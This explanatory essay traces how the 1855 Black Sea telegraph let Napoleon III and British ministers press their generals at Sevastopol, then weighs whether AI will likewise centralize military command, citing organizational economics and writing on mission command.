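# The Crimean War telegraph and centralized command as a precedent for AI

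## What did the telegraph change in the Crimea in 1855?

The Crimean War (1853–1856) set Russia against the Ottoman Empire, Britain, France and, from early 1855, the Kingdom of Sardinia. In April 1855 a British firm laid a telegraph cable across the Black Sea, making this the first large war in which governments could exchange telegrams with their generals at the front. Historians often describe how the British and French governments then began to interfere in the siege of Sevastopol. Writers on military AI now cite the story as a warning about centralization, which means moving the right to decide from the people on the spot to a higher or more distant authority.

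The war grew out of Tsar Nicholas I's claim to a protectorate over the Christians of the Ottoman Empire, as Hamley recounts in *The War in the Crimea* (1891). The sultan refused, and in July 1853 Russian troops occupied his principalities on the Danube. Britain and France did not want Russia to control Constantinople, so they joined the Ottoman side in March 1854. That September their armies landed in the Crimea to take Sevastopol, the home port of Russia's Black Sea fleet. The siege lasted until September 1855.

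Lord Raglan commanded the British troops until he died in camp on 28 June 1855, and General James Simpson succeeded him. Both answered to the secretary for war in London, who was the Duke of Newcastle until Lord Panmure replaced him in February 1855. The secretary answered to the cabinet, which Lord Aberdeen led until January 1855 and Lord Palmerston led afterwards. François Canrobert commanded the French troops until he resigned in mid-May 1855 and Aimable Pélissier took over. They answered to the war minister, Marshal Vaillant, and above him to Emperor Napoleon III, who had his own campaign plan and, according to Hamley, no acquaintance of any kind with war.

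Commanders on the spot had always had a good deal of freedom, mainly because messages travelled slowly. Ministers had every right to give Raglan orders, but an order from London rested on a report that was days or weeks old and took as long again to reach him, by which time the Russians might have moved. It was more sensible to give a general his aim and wait for news. According to Hamley, the allied generals agreed on 23 April 1855 to assault Sevastopol on the 28th, after two days of bombardment. They later called off the assault, but by the fastest route of the previous autumn, word of the plan would have reached London at about the time the troops were due to attack.

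### The old route and the new one

In the autumn of 1854 the European telegraph network stopped well short of the Crimea. Peterson's *The Queen's Messenger*, which draws on British government archives, gives the fullest reconstruction of the route. A steamer took up to two days to carry a message from the Crimea some 300 nautical miles across the Black Sea to Varna, in present-day Bulgaria. A mounted courier, called a Tartar, then took at least sixty hours to reach Bucharest. The British consul there forwarded the message to Kronstadt (today's Brașov in Romania, not the Russian naval base), where it was telegraphed through Vienna to London.

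The Foreign Office expected all this to take five or six days, but one message took seven. According to a report of 17 November 1854, reproduced on The Victorian Web, the steamer *Trent* left the Crimea on 25 October and reached Varna the next day, and the two governments received its news on 1 November.

Raglan showed little enthusiasm for the faster service. When the foreign secretary, Lord Clarendon, proposed that the regular dispatch steamers call at Varna, Raglan replied that the timetable should stay as it was, though he and Canrobert would occasionally send telegrams that way. He gave no particular reason. Peterson suspects he disliked losing some of his independence. That may be right, but Raglan had already begun sending some dispatches through Varna a month before he replied.

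Accounts of the war give anything from two days to three weeks for the transmission time before the cable, that is, the time a message took to travel from sender to receiver. They disagree because they measure different things:

- Two days is the sea crossing alone.
- Sixty hours is the courier's ride alone.
- Five to seven days is the whole journey of a short message that went by wire for its last stage.
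- About twenty days is the time a full written report needed to reach London by sea and get into print.

William Howard Russell of *The Times* wrote the best-known report of that last kind. His account of the 25 October Charge of the Light Brigade appeared in mid-November. A brief notice of the battle had already run on 2 November, according to *Bodies on the wire*, an essay on the blog Geographical Imaginations.

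The usual figure for how long a message took once the cable was laid, about five hours, comes from a report in *The Times* that Peterson quotes. It covers messages in cipher from the Crimea to London and Paris in the line's first days, including relays. Other messages took longer. Hamley writes that in early May a telegram from Napoleon III reached Canrobert the day after the emperor sent it. *1855 Crimea Cable*, from History of the Atlantic Cable & Undersea Communications, reprints a *Scientific American* article from the same month that wrongly claimed Raglan was reporting to the War Office every few minutes.

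Long documents still went by ship and courier. Panmure received Raglan's written despatch of 29 May on 13 June, fifteen days later, according to The Edinburgh Gazette, which printed the text. News from elsewhere in the theater also had to reach the cable before it could be telegraphed. The same despatch records that Admiral Sir Edmund Lyons wrote a telegram on 25 May about the allied landing at Kertch, at the eastern end of the Crimea, but it did not leave Raglan's camp until the morning of the 27th. The telegraph therefore shortened delivery only for short messages, from roughly a week before April 1855 to between five hours and a day afterwards.

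### The Black Sea cable

Two separate projects, a land line and an undersea cable, produced that gain. The line from Vienna had reached Bucharest by December 1854. The French extended it to Varna under a convention that Britain and France signed on 1 February 1855, with the British paying half. The extension eliminated the courier's sixty-hour journey, and the undersea cable eliminated the steamer's two-day crossing. On Peterson's figures, the land line, which popular accounts seldom mention, saved slightly more time than the famous cable.

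The British government seems not to have considered a telegraph cable across the sea until a manufacturer offered one. R.S. Newall and Company, which had made most of the thousand miles of undersea cable then in service, sent its proposal to the War Department on 9 December 1854, and the department accepted within days. The price was £22,000, according to an 1859 telegraph manual reprinted by History of the Atlantic Cable & Undersea Communications. The scheme was bold because the longest cable of the day, from England to Holland, ran only 123 nautical miles.

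Most of Newall's cable was a single copper wire insulated with gutta-percha, a natural latex, and was about a third of an inch thick. Only the stretches near the shore had iron armor. Newall later said he would never have tried this if the war had not made it urgent. A North Sea gale upset his plans for the first ship, and a much smaller one, the *Argus*, sailed with the cable in late February. Nobody had sounded the deep middle of the Black Sea along the direct route, so Captain Spratt, a naval surveyor, persuaded the engineers to take a longer route through shallow water.

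The *Argus* began laying the cable from Cape Kaliakra, thirty miles up the coast from Varna, on 7 April. The line went dead that afternoon, possibly because a boat's anchor had snagged it, and the crew resumed work on the 10th. On the 13th they brought the end of the cable ashore below the monastery of St George, near the British supply port of Balaklava. They had laid 303 statute miles, by the count of the army engineer on board. The 1859 manual gives 150, which is far too low. A second, short cable then connected the cape to a point near Varna.

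Soldiers of the Royal Artillery operated the cable, according to the British Army's magazine Soldier (1955). At Varna the British station was about 300 yards from the French office that ran the land line. No wire connected the two, so runners carried every message between them. The line served the two governments first. Palmerston told Parliament in April that he could not yet say whether anyone else might use it. Geographical Imaginations notes that newspapers later sent short despatches over it. Once in order, the cable worked without interruption until early December 1855, three months after Sevastopol fell. Newall then found that someone had cut it at Balaklava with a sharp instrument, and his men repaired it at once.

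### When the line opened

The cable came ashore on 13 April. Hamley dates the telegraphic link with London and Paris to 25 April, while *Crimean War electric telegraph route*, a local history by the tour company Varna Eye, dates the first message from Balaklava to London to 28 April. The parliamentary record resolves most of these differences.

On 26 April, according to Hansard, Palmerston told the House of Commons that the telegraph was open. Minutes later Sir Charles Wood, the minister in charge of the navy, corrected him, saying that the cable had reached the Turkish coast but a gap remained between Varna and the cape. Wood also said that on the 25th he had received a message from Lyons dated the 24th. No courier could have covered the old route in a day, so the cable had carried at least one message by then, and the date Varna Eye gives for the first message is too late.

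Wood's information about the gap was probably out of date. The *Argus* had finished the short cable on 19 April, and the British consul at Varna expected the remaining stretch to be ready about two days later. According to the *Times* report, the undersea wire worked badly until the 25th, when engineers cleared an obstacle, and it carried cipher messages over the next two days. Hansard shows that by 30 April Wood believed the line was complete except perhaps where it crossed the Danube. He had that day received a message Raglan had dated 29 April, so a break at the river can have delayed messages by only hours. Hamley's 25 April is therefore a sound date for the start of regular service, even if an unbroken wire to London came a few days later.

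The first messages contained little news. On 28 April the Leader, a London weekly, reported from a telegram sent over the new line that the siege had not materially changed up to the 25th. Two days later members of Parliament pressed Wood for news, and he told them everything in Raglan's latest telegram, in which Raglan only acknowledged a despatch from Panmure and asked when the Sardinian troops would sail. But Palmerston had already seen a use for the telegraph, telling the Commons on 26 April that he would have Panmure urge the commander to send some information every day.

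### The field telegraph and the newspapers

A second telegraph, the field telegraph, linked Raglan's headquarters with Balaklava and the trenches but did not carry messages across the sea. Its two wagons, each with a plough to bury the wire, arrived on 7 December 1854, when the ground was frozen too hard to use them. According to Soldier, the engineers dug trenches by hand, laid the first three miles in nine days, and had 21 miles of line and eight stations by the end of the campaign (Geographical Imaginations says 24 miles). Cannonballs broke the wire, and so did soldiers who used the insulation for pipe stems. The headquarters station received about fifteen messages a day and sent thirteen. Those counts do not separate camp business from any messages from London, so they cannot be used to measure how heavily ministers used the cable.

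Newspapers put pressure on ministers well before the cable existed. In September 1854 Clarendon complained to the ambassador in Constantinople that the press and the telegraph were "enemies we had not taken into account". He meant the short telegrams that correspondents sent over the continental network. London papers printed them, and the contents could be in St Petersburg eight hours later. Russell's long letters, which came by sea three weeks late, did a different kind of damage by telling the public in detail how the army was living and dying. *The Times* also attacked the government for its slow news, and Peterson counts this pressure among the reasons ministers accepted Newall's offer so quickly.

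### What happened before the cable

The two most notorious British failures of the war came too early for the cable to have caused them. The Charge of the Light Brigade took place on 25 October 1854, exactly six months before regular cable service began and before the field telegraph had arrived. A mounted officer carried Raglan's written order to the cavalry, and the fatal misunderstanding arose on the battlefield.

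The telegraph also cannot be blamed for the supply disaster of the following winter, when troops went short of food, fuel and shelter within a few miles of their own port. Hamley blames a hurricane, a lack of transport and the army's system of administration. The scandal helped to bring down Aberdeen's government in January 1855, when Newall's cable had got no farther than the English coast.

Ministers could put pressure on a general without the telegraph. On 12 February 1855 Panmure sent Raglan a despatch accusing him of failing to learn the condition of his own army and of keeping the government in the dark, according to The Spectator's *Lord Panmure, the Duke of Newcastle, and the Crimean War* (1908). The cable did not start working until 25 April, more than two months later. Any argument that the telegraph caused political interference in the Crimea therefore has to rest on what came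 after that date: Napoleon III's telegrams to his generals, and the questions from London that Simpson complained of.

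## Did London and Paris use the telegraph to overrule their generals?

The best-known account of political interference by telegraph in the Crimea is in Tom Standage's popular history *The Victorian Internet* (1998), which a blog post, *Strange notions of the telegraph* (2013), quotes at length. Standage writes that trivial questions from London exasperated General Simpson so much that he "is said to have complained" that "the confounded telegraph has ruined everything". He also quotes A.W. Kinglake, who wrote an eight-volume history of the war (1863–1887). Kinglake thought that the British government had not abused the telegraph, but that the French fared much worse because Napoleon III could wire his wishes to Canrobert, who did not dare to evade them or argue with them.

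Kinglake's judgment was mostly right. Napoleon III tried to direct the siege by telegraph, and succeeded with Canrobert but not with Pélissier. British ministers took up a good deal of Simpson's time, but there is little evidence that they used the cable to tell him or Raglan how to fight.

### How good are the two quotations?

The evidence for Simpson's remark is weak. Standage presents it as hearsay. Peterson gives a different wording, "the telegraph has upset everything!", and his source is Major-General Nalder's history of the Royal Corps of Signals, published in 1958, a century after the war. Simpson may well have said something similar, but the exact wording is unreliable.

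Kinglake's verdict comes from his own published history, so its wording is much more certain. He may have meant his praise of London to apply to the whole war, but *The invasion of the Crimea* ends with Raglan's death, so it covers only the first nine weeks of regular cable service and none of Simpson's command.

### The emperor's plan and the recall from Kertch

The allies besieged Sevastopol but never surrounded it. They attacked only the southern half of the city, as Agnew explains in *The Great War That Almost Was* (1973), and the Russians could bring in supplies and fresh troops throughout. Napoleon III wanted to invest the city, that is, surround it so that nothing could reach it. Under his plan, one army would hold the trenches while two others marched inland, beat the Russian field army and cut the roads to the city.

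Napoleon III at first meant to lead the campaign himself, and told Palmerston so in a letter of 26 February. At a council of war at Windsor on 18 April, British and French ministers unanimously opposed his going. On 25 April he wrote to Queen Victoria that he would stay at home, but he did not give up the plan.

On 3 May British and French troops sailed for Kertch to cut the main supply route of the Russian army in the Crimea. That night Canrobert received a telegram from the emperor. In Hamley's summary, it told him that the time had come to march against the Russian field army and that he must not lose a day once the French reserve arrived from Constantinople, but it did not order him to call off the expedition. Canrobert evidently decided that he needed his men back. He sent a fast steamer to recall them, to Raglan's extreme dissatisfaction, and by 6 May the whole force was ashore again.

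The recall of the first Kertch expedition is the war's clearest case of a telegram undoing a decision that commanders in the field had already put into effect. The emperor's message would have taken about a week by the route used the previous autumn. The second expedition reached the straits of Kertch a day after sailing, so the first would probably have landed before Canrobert received the message.

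Canrobert resigned on 16 May. The recall had embarrassed him in front of his allies, but the immediate cause was the emperor's full plan, which an officer had just carried from Paris. It required French and Turkish troops to take over the British trenches so that Raglan could march inland. Canrobert and Omar Pasha, the Ottoman commander, said they could not do this, and Raglan refused to leave only part of his own army to guard his guns and port. Canrobert saw no way out, so he telegraphed his resignation, asked for his old division back and recommended Pélissier as his successor.

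### Pélissier and the "positive order"

Within days of taking command, Pélissier telegraphed Paris that he thought the allies could take Sevastopol by pressing the siege, and that marching large forces through unfamiliar narrow passes was too dangerous. He added that he had arranged with Raglan to storm the Russian outworks and send a second expedition to Kertch. He followed up with a letter asking for complete freedom of action.

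The government in Paris was angry. Marshal Vaillant, the war minister, complained in a telegram that no general or admiral had thought it his duty to consult the government about Kertch. The emperor assured Pélissier that "I don't pretend to command the army from here", but then told him how to manoeuvre and why he should not send 14,000 men to Kertch.

Pélissier took no notice. The expedition sailed on 23 May with 15,000 infantry, and the 9,000 Russians in the area withdrew without a fight, destroying their own coastal batteries and burning ten of their fourteen warships. The allies then cleared ships, corn and stores from the shores of the Sea of Azov. The recall of early May had delayed the expedition by about three weeks and warned the Russians, who made no use of the warning. Hamley points out that the expedition went some way towards the encirclement the emperor wanted, since it cut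 off much of the Russian army's food.

Shortly before 6 June Napoleon III tried again. He telegraphed what he called a "positive order" telling Pélissier not to devote himself to the siege until he had surrounded the city. Before it arrived, Pélissier had telegraphed that he was about to settle the last details with Raglan for an attack that would begin on the 7th. He went ahead. The French stormed the White Works and the Mamelon, two strong outworks in front of the main Russian line, and the British took a third called the Quarries. The attack succeeded, but the French lost 5,440 men and the British 693. The Russians lost about 5,000.

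The emperor waited seven days before replying by telegraph. He said that he had wanted to know the losses before offering congratulations, and that a general battle would have caused no more. He still ordered Pélissier to take the field. Pélissier replied, apparently on 16 June, that he could not carry out these orders and that they placed him "between insubordination and discredit". He asked the emperor to give him more freedom or let him resign a command he could not exercise "at the end, sometimes paralysing, of an electric wire".

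### The assault of 18 June

Two days later the allies attacked the Malakoff and the Redan, the strongpoints of the main Russian line, and failed at both. Hamley blames Pélissier for two decisions he made just beforehand. Pélissier removed General Bosquet, who knew the ground, and gave his troops to a general newly arrived from France, who had thirty-six hours to learn it. He also cancelled the two-hour bombardment he and Raglan had planned for the morning, choosing to attack at daybreak instead. Raglan disliked the change but accepted it.

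The Russians had repaired their works overnight and their guns were ready. One French general mistook a stray shell for the signal and attacked too early. Most of the French, some 25,000 men, only exchanged fire with the defenders on the parapets, and the British columns lost too many men to make a serious assault. Four of the six officers who led the allied attacks died. Counting the bombardment of the 17th and 18th, the French lost 3,500 men, the British 1,500 and the Russians 5,400.

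Pélissier had been clear-headed before he made these mistakes. Kinglake, as Hamley reports, suggested that the emperor's telegrams had caused him extreme anguish, and even that it lasted eight days. Pélissier did tell Vaillant that the government's silence about the victory of 7 June had "surprised and afflicted" him and that the telegrams since then had hurt him more. On the night of the 17th he reported that he had waited all day for an answer to his despatch of the 16th without receiving one.

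But both mistakes have other possible explanations. Pélissier was angry with Bosquet, who had wanted to postpone the assault and had failed to pass on a captured plan of the Malakoff. Pélissier said he changed the hour because the Russians would see his troops gathering in the trenches after daylight. Hamley thinks this a bad reason, because a bombardment would have warned the Russians anyway and attacking without one left their guns intact. It may still have been Pélissier's real reason. Kinglake's suggestion is plausible, but nothing that Hamley quotes from Pélissier connects the telegrams with either mistake.

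Pélissier's failed attack on 18 June went against the emperor's instructions. For weeks, the emperor had been telling him not to assault the fortress until he had surrounded it.

### How much of this was due to the telegraph?

The emperor's plan had merit. Hamley, who had served in the Crimea, accepts that beating the Russian field army and cutting its roads would have brought a quick surrender. He also says that the Russians could hold out on 18 June only because fresh troops kept arriving from outside, which surrounding Sevastopol would have prevented. In his view, the emperor's mistake was to insist that no other plan could work.

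The plan probably came from the Crimea. Hamley thinks the emperor got the idea from General Niel, an engineer he had sent there as his adviser, who had studied the fortress at first hand. The dispute was therefore between two officers in the same camp, and the cable let the emperor side with one of them within a day.

The emperor could interfere without the telegraph. He sent letters, an officer with the detailed plan, and Niel, whose presence had weighed on Canrobert well before the end of April. Tuckwell writes in *A. W. Kinglake*, a short biography of the historian, that secret instructions to Canrobert came to light after the emperor's fall and explained much of the general's strange behavior. Canrobert had also wavered before the telegraph line opened. In April he had refused to follow a very heavy bombardment with an assault, and Niel wrote that Canrobert was decisive about anything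 far off but drew back when the moment came.

Pélissier is the best evidence that the telegraph did not give the emperor control. He received more direct orders than Canrobert had, and he disobeyed them for a month. After 18 June the emperor nearly replaced him with Niel. Pélissier then wrote a long letter on the risks of a campaign inland, arguing that a defeat there would be far worse than a failed assault from the trenches. The letter impressed the emperor, and Vaillant came to agree with Pélissier. By July Vaillant was telling both generals that the time for field operations had passed.

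Sevastopol fell in September to the kind of attack that Pélissier had wanted all along. The victory was narrow, since the French held the Malakoff while the other assaults failed, and it does not prove that he was right about the alternative, which nobody tried. But it strengthened his position. When the emperor urged him that autumn to advance on Simferopol, in the middle of the peninsula, Pélissier described the Russian positions as worse than the ramparts of Sevastopol and said that he would attack if the emperor gave the order. Hamley records no such order, and the emperor seems to have become less enthusiastic once the responsibility was back with him.

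The telegraph made the recall from Kertch possible and removed the delay that had allowed generals to act first and explain later. But whether a general obeyed Napoleon III still depended on the general, so the telegraph itself did less than Kinglake's phrase about the emperor and the wire suggests.

### What London did with the cable

London distracted its generals more than it overruled them. The best evidence is a letter Simpson wrote to Panmure on 7 July 1855, nine days after Raglan's death, which Orman quotes in *Early Adopters Win Wars* (2025). Simpson wrote that he was at his desk "from four in the morning throughout the whole day" when he should have been outside attending to more important things. He blamed "the two mails a-week, and the electric telegraph". He called the paperwork his great difficulty, but did not complain that anyone in London was telling him where to attack.

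The letter also helps explain a figure that often accompanies the story. According to Peterson, Simpson reportedly spent up to fourteen hours a day answering telegrams. The hours fit the letter, but Simpson was describing all his correspondence. About fifteen telegraph messages reached his headquarters each day, and they seem unlikely to have filled fourteen hours on their own.

Much of the burden came from the way Britain ran its army. According to Agnew, at the start of the war one department paid the troops, another supplied them and a third arranged their transport, while the artillery and engineers answered to a separate office. In many cases their only common superior was the Queen. France had a single war office. Peterson adds that Simpson had no proper staff to handle requests from so many offices, so he answered them himself. The telegraph made this worse, but it would have been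 much less of a burden to a general with a competent staff.

In the most famous of London's telegrams, Panmure recommended an officer, "young Dowbiggin", to Simpson's attention "if he is fit, and you have a vacancy". The sentence came in the middle of a rather long message about many other matters. In the popular version, Panmure interrupted the business of the war to tell Simpson to "Take care of Dowb". Palmerston read the actual words to the House of Commons on 10 March 1856, according to Hansard.

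Palmerston had an obvious interest in making the telegram look harmless, and he did not want to lay the full text before the House. But he offered to show it to Sir De Lacy Evans, the general who had raised the question, so he is unlikely to have misquoted it. In the real message, Panmure asked for a favor and set two conditions. A general might find it awkward to refuse his own minister, but Panmure left the decision to him. The telegram is a fairly good example of ministers wasting a general's time, but it had nothing to do with the conduct of the siege.

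Napoleon III's "positive order" to Pélissier is the one hint that London pressed Raglan more strongly. In it, the emperor said that the British government was writing to Raglan in the same sense, meaning that it too wanted the city surrounded first. Hamley does not quote what London wrote, and the emperor may have exaggerated. Raglan still joined the attack of 7 June. If ministers did press him to wait, he treated it as advice, and there is no sign that they punished him for attacking.

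Not every commander resented the cable. Peterson quotes Admiral Lyons as saying that it shortened the war by two or three months. The quotation comes from a later inquiry into undersea cables, where it appears on the same page as testimony from Newall, who sold the line and may have passed the quotation to the inquiry.

British ministers became more insistent after Sevastopol fell. On 31 October 1855 Clarendon, the foreign secretary, wrote to the British ambassador in Paris that it was important to give the generals "positive orders" to drive the Russians out of the Crimea before winter. The phrase was Napoleon III's, but the emperor had told Pélissier which operation to carry out first, while Clarendon named a result. He allowed that it might prove impossible, and suggested harassing the Russians through the winter if it did. Hamley says that the British government left the method to the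 generals on the spot. This is close to what armies now call mission command, in which commanders give subordinates an aim and let them choose how to reach it. Vaillant and Pélissier thought a winter advance too risky, the emperor agreed, and the armies stayed where they were.

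## Does AI move decisions to the center as the telegraph did?

Writers who compare the telegraph with today's military technology draw different lessons from it. Orman, who co-founded a drone company, calls the telegraph "the invention of micromanagement", yet her essay urges armies to adopt new weapons early. In her account, governments got the telegraph before they had learned to organize themselves around it, and she compares it to drones. WTOP's *The telegraph and the birth of real-time military command* (2026), part of a series sponsored by the shipbuilder HII, claims that the telegraph "centralized authority", but its example is Abraham Lincoln reading reports and sending instructions from the War Department's telegraph office. *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (Jensen and Kwon, 2025) does discuss AI, but it mentions the telegraph only as something that helped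 armies coordinate scattered formations.

Theo Lipsky, a US Army captain, comes closest to the usual warning about AI and centralized command in a 2025 essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, though he does not mention the telegraph. He starts from Leo Tolstoy, who served as a young artillery officer in besieged Sevastopol and later, in *War and Peace*, described generals who thought they were directing battles they did not understand. Lipsky fears that AI will give armies the same kind of commander in the form of software.

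The historian Glen O'Hara has objected that histories of the telegraph read the present into the past. Orman's essay supports his objection in one respect. She writes that command suffered once ministers had the telegraph, and that the war's notorious organizational disaster "followed suit", but the British troops went hungry in the winter before the cable opened. She also quotes a Russian grand duke who complained that ministries in the capital lacked the information to run things from a distance, and she attributes that problem to how Nicholas I had organized his army.

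The objection does not rule out the comparison, because the recall from Kertch did depend on a fast telegram. But it does mean the comparison needs a mechanism that could work in both periods, and economists have proposed one.

### Asking and knowing

Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013), in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, begin with two jobs that technology changed in opposite directions. A century ago, a distant ambassador could decide even questions of war and peace because asking home took too long. Ambassadors now take instructions and seldom make major decisions. Nurses, meanwhile, can now diagnose and treat many complaints that used to require a doctor. Their explanation is that communication technology makes it easier to ask someone else, while information technology makes it easier to know the answer yourself.

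Their theory simplifies a model that Luis Garicano published in 2000, and an even simpler version shows how it works. A commander on the spot faces a stream of cases, some common and some rare. Local knowledge costs c per unit. With z units of it, the chance that a case is beyond the commander is e^(−λz), where λ measures how quickly learning covers the common cases. Each case that the commander refers upward costs h, which includes both the delay and the time of whoever answers. The average cost per case is therefore

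cz + h·e^(−λz)

One more unit of knowledge costs c and saves λh·e^(−λz) in referrals, so learning pays until the two are equal. At that point the share of cases going upward is

e^(−λz) = c/(λh)

This holds as long as c is smaller than λh. Otherwise local learning is not worth the cost and every case goes up.

Suppose λ and c are both 1. If the referral cost, h, is 8, the commander refers 12.5% of cases. A telegraph that cuts h to 2 raises the share to 50%. If local knowledge then becomes easier to acquire and c falls to 0.25, the share returns to 12.5%. The telegraph cut h but changed c very little. AI can cut both, so we can't tell from the model alone whether it will move decisions toward the center or away from it.

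The model fits the ambassador's case better than Pélissier's. It assumes that superiors know everything their subordinates know and more, and that subordinates send questions up because they want help. Napoleon III knew little about war and sent his telegrams unasked. Bloom and colleagues discuss a rival theory that fits him better, in which superiors delegate because subordinates are better informed, and accept the risk that subordinates want something different. On that theory, any technology that keeps the center better informed encourages centralization, whether a telegraph or an AI system.

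To test the referral model, Bloom and colleagues matched a 2006 survey of plant managers with records of the software in use at about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. The survey asked how much a plant manager could invest without approval from head office, and who decided on hiring, new products and sales. Managers had more autonomy in firms with enterprise resource planning, software that tracks orders, stocks and machine failures in one system. Workers had more autonomy in firms with design and manufacturing software. Both groups had less autonomy in firms with internal data networks.

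Firms that already trust their managers may buy different software, so the economists also looked at influences on adoption from outside the firm. They used a firm's distance from Walldorf, the German town where the leading planning software originated, and the effect of national regulation on the price of data links. Both checks strengthened the results. This is fairly good evidence that the two kinds of technology have opposite effects on centralization. But the evidence predates today's AI and comes from factories, where managers, unlike military commanders, don't face an enemy trying to deceive them.

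### Does AI favor headquarters?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, expect AI to move decisions toward the center. They start from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that no central planner could ever collect what people know about their own circumstances, so decisions had to stay with those people. They think AI weakens this argument by turning know-how that used to exist only in people's heads into data that headquarters can copy, and by letting headquarters process far more data at once.

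Their model shows how much the second change could matter. Suppose that directing N local units together multiplies the value of each manager's extra effort by g, that a manager working alone would keep a fraction a of that value, and that headquarters can keep track of only K units. Central control is certain to be better if

g > (N/K) × (1 + a(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With ten units and a = ½, a headquarters that can follow five of them needs g to be above 3.2. If AI lets it follow all ten, that threshold falls to 1.6. The model is about who should own a firm's assets, so it applies only loosely to armies, but it explains why leaders' limited attention used to protect their subordinates.

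One of their best examples is Mrs. Fields Cookies, where in the 1980s a computer system at headquarters sent each store instructions on when to mix dough, when to bake and when to hand out free samples. The co-founder Debbi Fields said the company had "removed the decision-making process from the store level". In the referral model, such easy access to expert knowledge should have given store managers more freedom, but it gave them less because the knowledge reached them as instructions. Making knowledge easier to get locally therefore helps a commander on the spot only if the organization lets the commander use it to decide.

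Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that local decisions keep an advantage in some conditions, including rare situations with little data, turbulence, and slow or unreliable links. They mention drones in combat, which may have to respond within milliseconds. War tends to produce all these conditions at once, so their case for centralizing decisions is weaker on a battlefield than in a chain of cookie shops. However, they expect the exceptions to shrink as AI improves.

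Goldfarb's reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, points out that much unwritten knowledge sits at headquarters. A restaurant franchise, for example, keeps its skill in marketing and supply at the center, while the local outlet follows a manual. AI could give the local owner that skill and make it possible to manage without the center. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also allow for this possibility, but think the gains from coordination will usually outweigh it. The military equivalent of that owner would be a captain whose software can do the work of a divisional intelligence staff. Neither side has much evidence yet about which kind of knowledge AI will move faster.

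### Moltke's wire

Prussia's war with Austria in 1866 is a well-known case of a commander using the telegraph sparingly. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the Prussian general staff, directed the opening marches by telegraph from Berlin and joined the armies in Bohemia only a few days before they won the battle of Königgrätz on 3 July. He mostly sent short directives and left the details to the army commanders. Eleven years earlier, Napoleon III had used the same technology to tell Pélissier how to manoeuvre.

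Moltke delegated partly because he had to, so his example is limited evidence that good doctrine can offset the telegraph's pull toward central command. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, an article in The Defence Horizon Journal, says that Prussian generals developed mission command mainly because nineteenth-century armies had become too spread out and too fast for anyone to control a battle centrally. The telegraph also did not reach everyone. On the night before Königgrätz, a mounted officer carried the order that brought the Prussian Second Army to the battlefield. Generals whose network reaches every platoon would need much more self-control to delegate as Moltke did.

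The same article reports that armed forces struggle to adopt mission command, and that the French Army has found that some centralizing digital tools slow down or discourage initiative among subordinates. The article still predicts that Western armies will use AI to empower junior leaders, because they have a long tradition of delegating. That may prove right, but the French experience suggests that armies need to protect this tradition when they adopt centralizing software.

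### Drone video and the case for mission command

Drone video gives a headquarters a view of the fighting that does not depend on the general's own report, which Napoleon III never had. Roger McDermott, a specialist on the Russian military also writing for the Modern War Institute, warns of "technologically enabled micromanagement" in Ukraine. A brigade commander watching live pictures can see what only a battalion, company or platoon commander would have seen in earlier wars, and can send instructions almost at once. McDermott does not name a brigade where this micromanagement has happened, so the pattern is plausible but not yet documented.

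He points out that an icon on a digital map shows where a company is, but not whether its leader has slept in the past two days or whether the soldiers trust their replacements. His historical example is Aleksandr Svechin, who commanded a Russian regiment in 1915. Headquarters ordered Svechin to stay forward, but the order arrived hours after he had begun to withdraw, and his division then sent him something close to a reprimand for not obeying it. The example also counts partly against his argument, because a live video link would probably have prevented that mistake.

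Video is a communication technology, and its reach is limited because one colonel can watch only a few screens. AI loosens that limit. Matei and Reed (2025) report in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* that Ukraine's Avengers software detects enemy equipment by analyzing thousands of video streams at once. This is the increase in K that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe, and it would let a headquarters interfere in many more places if it wanted to.

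Matei and Reed nevertheless think that AI can strengthen mission command. They want large amounts of data to flow up from the field and only short, relevant guidance to flow back down, with AI doing the sorting. In the scene that opens their article, a Ukrainian intelligence captain sees a single alert about a halted armored column and requests a strike without reading the full feeds. They make a fair point that junior officers now receive more data than they can handle and end up depending on higher headquarters. They also admit that the new visibility may tempt senior leaders to micromanage every tactical decision.

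Jensen and Kwon describe a similar future, in which an infantry company in 2028 has its own drones, satellite data and terrain models, and software suggests where to fight. They argue that AI will add to mission command rather than replace it if the army trains its officers to understand the software. In the referral model, both articles describe a fall in c. Both rely mainly on scenarios and on what current systems can do. Neither compares how much freedom junior officers had before and after they received AI, which is the evidence that would settle the question.

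### When the model holds the authority

The captain in Matei and Reed's scene is free to act, but software, not the captain or headquarters, chose the one alert he acts on. Bloom and colleagues sketch a version of their model in which a machine takes over the most routine cases from the worker, while the manager decides as much as before.

Lipsky goes further, arguing that if officers at every level consult the same model, the result is centralization "not at the top, but within an imperfect model". The army would lose the ingenuity of subordinates, and its doctrine lists using that ingenuity among the purposes of mission command.

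Giving officers the same AI model does not by itself centralize their decisions. Officers already share manuals and training, and mission command depends on that common background. The same model may also give different advice to two platoons that feed it different reports. Judgment shifts from officers to the model only if they usually follow its advice, and that shift becomes dangerous when the model makes the same mistake everywhere.

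Officers who rely on the same AI model can all make the same mistake at once. Suppose that ten platoon leaders each have a one-in-ten chance of falling for a certain enemy trick. If they judge independently, the chance that all ten fall for it is one in ten billion. If they all follow one model that has the same error rate and is either right for everyone or wrong for everyone, the chance is one in ten. The average number of mistakes is the same in both cases, but an enemy who finds the model's weakness can use it against the whole force. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but it would also give officers more reason to stop checking its output. Lipsky's argument therefore still applies as AI improves, but it depends on how much officers defer to the software, and his support for that part is general research on automation bias, not evidence from units in the field.

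He proposes that the army keep AI mostly to simple, high-volume tasks such as forecasting fuel needs, and that officers learn to plan without it first and requalify throughout their careers. He also wants exercises in which officers receive deliberately faulty models, much as George Marshall gave students bad maps at the Infantry School between the world wars. These exercises would help test his claim by showing how often officers notice that the model is wrong. Goldfarb's reply suggests another safeguard. He expects competition between models to limit any one developer's power, and an army that used models from different makers would probably also have fewer shared mistakes.

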